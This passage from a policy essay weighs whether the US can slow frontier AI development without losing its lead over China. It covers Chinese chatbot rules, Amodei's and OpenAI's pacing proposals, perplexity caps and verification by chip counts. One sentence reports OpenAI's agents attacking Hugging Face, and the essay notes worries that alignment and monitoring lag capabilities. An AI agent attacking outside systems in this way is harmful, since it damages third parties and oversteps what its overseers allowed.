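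Some safety rules might lengthen the US lead over China. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and good security makes the models harder for China to copy. Safety rules might also help prevent a bad accident, which could lead a frightened government to impose much harsher rules.

### Whether deregulation would preserve a lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law in Shenzhen, accepts that AI is a matter of national security but disputes that dropping rules would deliver what its supporters promise. He argues that it would do so only if a faster country kept its lead, regulation slowed companies substantially, and the speed gained made the country safer on balance.

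On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentages on easy tests exaggerate how close two models are, but the gap in months has also been short. On the second, he relies largely on research into environmental rules, which generally finds that they have small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encourage cleaner inventions. This is reasonable evidence that regulation need not ruin an industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where a few months may matter more than in an industry such as cement. His third point is the strongest, because stolen or badly guarded AI can help an enemy write malicious software or a terrorist design a pathogen, and a country that removes safeguards is exposed to both.

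The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that going faster may not even lengthen the American lead, because competitors learn from each American advance what to copy. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. It said little about how o1 worked, but other developers now knew that the approach would succeed, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those technologies depend on factories and expertise that is hard to acquire, while ideas about AI spread through papers, products and employees who change jobs.

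If they are right, slowing down would hurt America less than it seems, because Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too, though probably not by as much, since DeepSeek and Moonshot also have ideas of their own. Arbel and Tokson are less convincing when they compare a lead in AI to a lead in any other industry. They doubt that self-improving AI would make progress exponential, but the acceleration in 2026 makes that harder to dismiss than when they wrote in May.

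### China's own rules

Chinese companies face binding national rules on AI, although American opponents of regulation often write as if they faced none. China had such rules before the United States had any comparable proposal close to passing. Since 2022 companies have had to register algorithms that recommend content. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and file the model with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. The regulator had accepted 302 such services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures and sound.

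The assessments take substantial work. A 2024 technical standard requires a developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

These rules exist mainly to protect the Communist Party, and much of the testing concerns political content. They do little about loss of control, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so DeepSeek can train whatever it likes. They therefore don't prove that strict safety rules on training would place little burden on companies. But Chinese companies have had to pass a government check before releasing a chatbot and have had far fewer chips than their competitors, and they still came within months of the best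 American models. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI would lose its lead by publishing a safety policy.

### When small costs add up

Alexander himself raises the best objection to his argument, which is that he may have underestimated the cost of each rule by a factor of ten, and there may be ten such rules. If each added 10 per cent to the cost of training, the total would double. By the formula above, that would lose four to seven months, about as long as the American lead in models. A legislator considering one rule at a time might never notice the combined effect, since each rule looks affordable alone.

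Separate state laws make this more likely. A company that has to satisfy one federal office can build a single testing process, but fifty states may each define a dangerous model differently, ask for reports at different times and allow different people to sue. OpenAI exaggerated the problem by counting every state bill, but the worry about conflicting state rules is sound. New York's governor seems to have shared it, since she had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law before signing it in December 2025.

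This is a good argument for a single national rule. It does not justify the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended state laws for ten years without replacing them with a federal standard. It also does not apply to a federal executive order.

### How the companies came to ask for limits

In May 2026, Anthropic was still urging America and its allies to avoid "squandering our advantage". In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Mythos proved AI models were tools of global strategic consequence, and that governments had to get a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" moving. By September, after seeing AI begin to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, both he and OpenAI's chief executive wanted to slow down.

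OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Altman said that progress on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) would probably set the company's pace from then on, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Three days later his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) also report, in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that week, describing a race between OpenAI and Anthropic and accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

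Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, he wrote, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now there was plenty to study, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing, Amodei means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. He proposed three steps:

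1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to check compliance.

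The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported outside auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

The companies also had commercial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Karpf does not think the industry should regulate itself. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom an industry-funded campaign helped defeat in June, observed that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do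 the opposite. OpenAI's president was still financing a campaign against state AI laws that autumn.

Self-interest explains the timing less well, since a company in the lead could also have gained by speeding up. Going too fast had already hurt OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models in September and then canceled a release. If a company expects that it will sometimes have to stop, it loses less when its competitors have to stop too.

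### Slowing down by the size of the lead

Amodei still saw a contest with China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise an authoritarian country would overtake them. So, like Aschenbrenner, he treated the lead as time that could be used for safety.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but the best American models were only about three to eight months ahead of China's for most of 2026. Democracies could not gain even one extra year from that lead alone. They would first have to lengthen it, for example with tighter chip controls, or persuade China to slow down as well. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted by 2028 matches the extra time Amodei asked for, which helps to explain why he supports both pacing and export controls.

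The lead would run out gradually. If American companies worked at a fraction *r* of their full speed while China kept its pace, a lead of *L* months would last

*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

If America slowed AI development to half speed while China continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. At three-quarters speed, it would last two years. Either way, America would have gained six months for safety work by the time China caught up. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

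Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of CEOs calling for one. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to his view of AI leadership as a key part of the competition with China, and describes Congress as too divided to act. Trump restated the premise that the winner dominates but did not estimate how much of the US lead a slowdown would use up.

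Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had given a better reason a few days earlier. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese would not, and if they pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. An unconditional, open-ended American pause could fairly be called a gift to China, but Amodei proposed a narrower slowdown, limited by the size of the American lead. He would need to know how big that lead was at any moment, though, and China might conceal its best model. Beijing had also shown no interest in slowing down.

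The writer Stefan Bauschard criticizes Amodei from the other direction in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he claims. Bauschard argues that Amodei doesn't make clear which abilities China would lead in or how a slightly better model would bring military domination. He also finds it odd to assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

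*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the most detailed case that America could slow down without falling behind China. Parrack assumes there are good safety reasons to slow down, and proposes limiting research while letting companies keep selling AI. He thinks America's real advantage is having nine times as much compute as China, rather than its lead of a few months in models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The company could then match China's pace with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

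Parrack also calculates how much compute would be left for other uses. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, America has 9, and China uses half a unit for research. If America does the same, it has 8.5 units left to run AI across its economy and armed forces, while China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If several American companies each matched China's research compute, America would have less left, but the ratio would still be large.

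His argument depends on keeping the chip advantage and keeping American models out of Chinese hands. He concedes that the lead of a few months is nearly illusory if China can steal the weights overnight, so improving security would be an urgent use of any time a slowdown gains. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that China discovers a much better method that needs few chips, which would make the nine-to-one advantage less reassuring.

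### Pressing China into a deal

A joint slowdown would give both countries more time than either could take alone. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides.

Chips are the obvious thing to restrict. China would have a reason to negotiate if refusing meant losing more of its foreign compute, as Moonshot has feared since the new rule on rented chips. But Beijing would gain nothing by slowing down if Washington intended to keep the controls whatever China did. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore hard to reconcile with Anthropic's preferred future, in which China is one to two years behind, and with Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991". China might accept equal limits,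 but it has little reason to agree to either of those. Pressure could also convince Beijing that it has to race, so Washington's offer would have to be as credible as its threat.

### A common measure and its faults

Companies that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its loss is

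loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8, so lower scores are better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own results, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood.

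Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November, asking companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. By superintelligence they mean AI far more capable than people, whereas the government now uses the word for all AI. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes countries' "growing stake" in developing the most capable systems, and calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Like Amodei, they asked for rules without asking countries to stop competing.

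*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those terms, a careful company has no assurance that its competitors will hold back too, and getting that assurance was one of OpenAI's main reasons for wanting shared rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still doubts that perplexity can serve as the limit. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Much of a model's skill at code and science comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for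 solving problems. A limit on perplexity would not capture that skill and would push companies to put more effort into the second stage.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested part of this objection. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, which is a substantial slowdown but not the firm ceiling on ability that Altman and Brockman want. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially since a cap would give companies new reasons to improve everything else.

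### Checking that everyone has slowed down

An agreement between American companies could rely on evaluators working inside them. Amodei's evaluators would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. This would make it harder for a company to show inspectors a weak model while running a stronger one in private. The evaluators would need the right to report what they found, and someone other than the company would have to choose and pay them.

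Suppose China and the United States agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Each would need to check that the other complied, and the easiest thing to count is chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. A secret run of that size would take about eight years with 10,000 of them. With 100,000, as many as Musk's first data centre in Memphis held, it would take less than ten months, but the site would draw about 150 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site that large. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips they found with the number factories had made, and location reports from the chips would help to find any that were missing.

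Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are being used for. The same data centre can answer customers' questions and train new models, so inspectors would also need records of how it used its chips. A country could also spread a training run over many smaller sites, at some loss of efficiency. As methods improve, a model of a given ability takes less compute to train, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Inspectors could catch some of what the chip count missed by testing the models, but only if they could be sure they were testing the best model at the site.

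Inspectors who can tell whether a company is breaking the limit may also learn how its models work, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Both teams could measure and scan what came out without learning how to build it. AI models leave a data centre over a cable, so inspectors would have to go inside. So far, China and the United States have agreed only to talk about comparing their tests.
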